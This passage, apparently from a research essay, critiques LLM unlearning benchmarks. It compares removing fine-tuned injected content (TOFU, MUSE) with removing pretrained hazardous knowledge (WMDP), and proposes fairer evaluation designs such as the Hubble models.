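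The researchers calculated these values for the forget set, for related texts to be kept, and for general text from Wikipedia. They call a run a "no-op" if CoFi changed by less than 1.5% on all three. They tested 12 methods, and also tested eight of them with added noise, so each model had 20 runs per benchmark. The table shows the number of no-ops.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
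| WMDP (pretrained) | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| TOFU (injected) | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| MUSE News (injected) | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The paper connects this difference with untraining, which only has to remove the influence of particular texts. Undoing light fine-tuning may require little change inside the model, while removing hazardous knowledge spread through pretraining may require a lot. The paper also warns that a no-op could be correct untraining or a failure to remove anything, and that only the model's behaviour can show which it is.

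On TOFU, most of the no-op runs seem to have failed to unlearn, since perplexity on the test texts rose by less than 10%. Successful untraining should raise it far more on the forget set, roughly sixfold based on the answer probabilities that Batorski and Swoboda reported for the target and retrained models. The paper also lists only one learning rate per method across benchmarks, so settings that suited WMDP may have been too weak for TOFU. The counts are therefore poor evidence that injected content takes little change to remove.

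Many methods changed the model substantially on MUSE Books, so its results do not fit a simple division between injected and pretrained content. They are more useful for showing where the change occurred. On Llama 3.1 8B, NPO changed CoFi by 13.29% on the novels and 0.03% on the related texts to be kept. On WMDP, it changed CoFi by 6.06% on the hazardous material and 12.24% on related harmless material. NPO thus seems to target the injected novels precisely but to change pretrained knowledge indiscriminately.

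Part of that precision may come from the benchmark. In the same model, the retained texts in MUSE Books shared more of their most sensitive weights with general Wikipedia text than with the novels. A method could therefore preserve the retained texts without being very selective. Related material in WMDP is harder to preserve, if the paper is right that it depends on many of the same weights as the hazardous material. This gives some support to the part of the objection about entanglement, though the researchers offer this explanation as an interpretation, not a demonstrated mechanism.

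### What the defence protects

Researchers using this design know what text the model was fine-tuned on and have a retrained model for comparison, so they can assess how closely a method imitates retraining after fine-tuning. They can also test the measurements themselves, because checking whether a score can detect knowledge requires models known to have it and models known to lack it. Neither use requires injected knowledge to behave like pretrained knowledge.

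Injected content is also realistic in some cases. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) calls unlearning from fine-tuned models "a common scenario", since fine-tuning can introduce sensitive content or private user data. For example, a company might fine-tune an open model on its customer records and later receive a deletion request from a customer. TOFU imitates that situation reasonably well if the company's training resembles the benchmark's.

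But a company in this position still has the base model and its own records, so it is often simpler to fine-tune again without the deleted ones. At the scale of MUSE, that takes a few GPU-hours at most. Unlearning becomes worthwhile when the fine-tuning is much larger, when requests arrive constantly, or when the company has trained the model further since adding the records. TOFU and MUSE do not cover the last case, because in both, unlearning starts straight after the fine-tuning.

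Neither defence applies to claims about hazardous knowledge or famous books learned in pretraining. For such claims, a good score on injected content is a reason to test a method further, and Deeb and Roger's results show how misleading that score can be on its own.

### Narrowing the gap

One solution is to insert the forget set during pretraining. *Hubble* (2025) is a set of language models made for this kind of research. Some were pretrained on data that included chosen texts. Matching standard models were pretrained without those texts, so they serve as a reference for testing the removal of pretrained knowledge. The researchers applied RMU, SatImp and representation rerouting, which changes activations as RMU does, to a model with 8 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens. No method achieved the goal of matching the standard model on the inserted texts while preserving performance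 on everything else.

*Hubble* would also allow a cleaner comparison than any of those above. An experimenter could fine-tune a standard model on the inserted texts until it knew them as well as the model pretrained on them, then apply the same unlearning methods to both. The texts and the architecture would be identical, so a difference in the results would come from how the models had learned the content.

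Few groups can pretrain models of this size, but experimenters can make the fine-tuning less artificial. They can scatter the forget set through a longer run of ordinary text, then continue training on ordinary text so that the forget set is not the last thing the model learns. Adding many paraphrases would imitate how facts appear on the web, but it could make the test easier, since paraphrased facts have proved easier to unlearn. Linking the invented facts to each other and to real ones would address entanglement more directly. For example, an invented author could have taught another invented author or written for a real newspaper. The experimenter would have to decide in advance which linked facts the model should keep.

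Deeb and Roger recommend a second test on knowledge that the model already has, which is the easiest improvement to make. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, tested their method on real people from Wikipedia and the invented authors in TOFU. They checked whether the model could name a person from a description and supply facts when given the name. Their method unlearns statements that the model generates about the person, so it needs no list of training documents and can run the same way on both groups.

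For a fair comparison, the two tests should use similar kinds of facts, in equal numbers, that the model answers about equally well before unlearning. The experimenter should tune each method separately on each test and compare the damage at the same level of forgetting. A method that succeeds only on the injected facts may still be useful for deleting recently added records, and its developers can limit their claim to that use.
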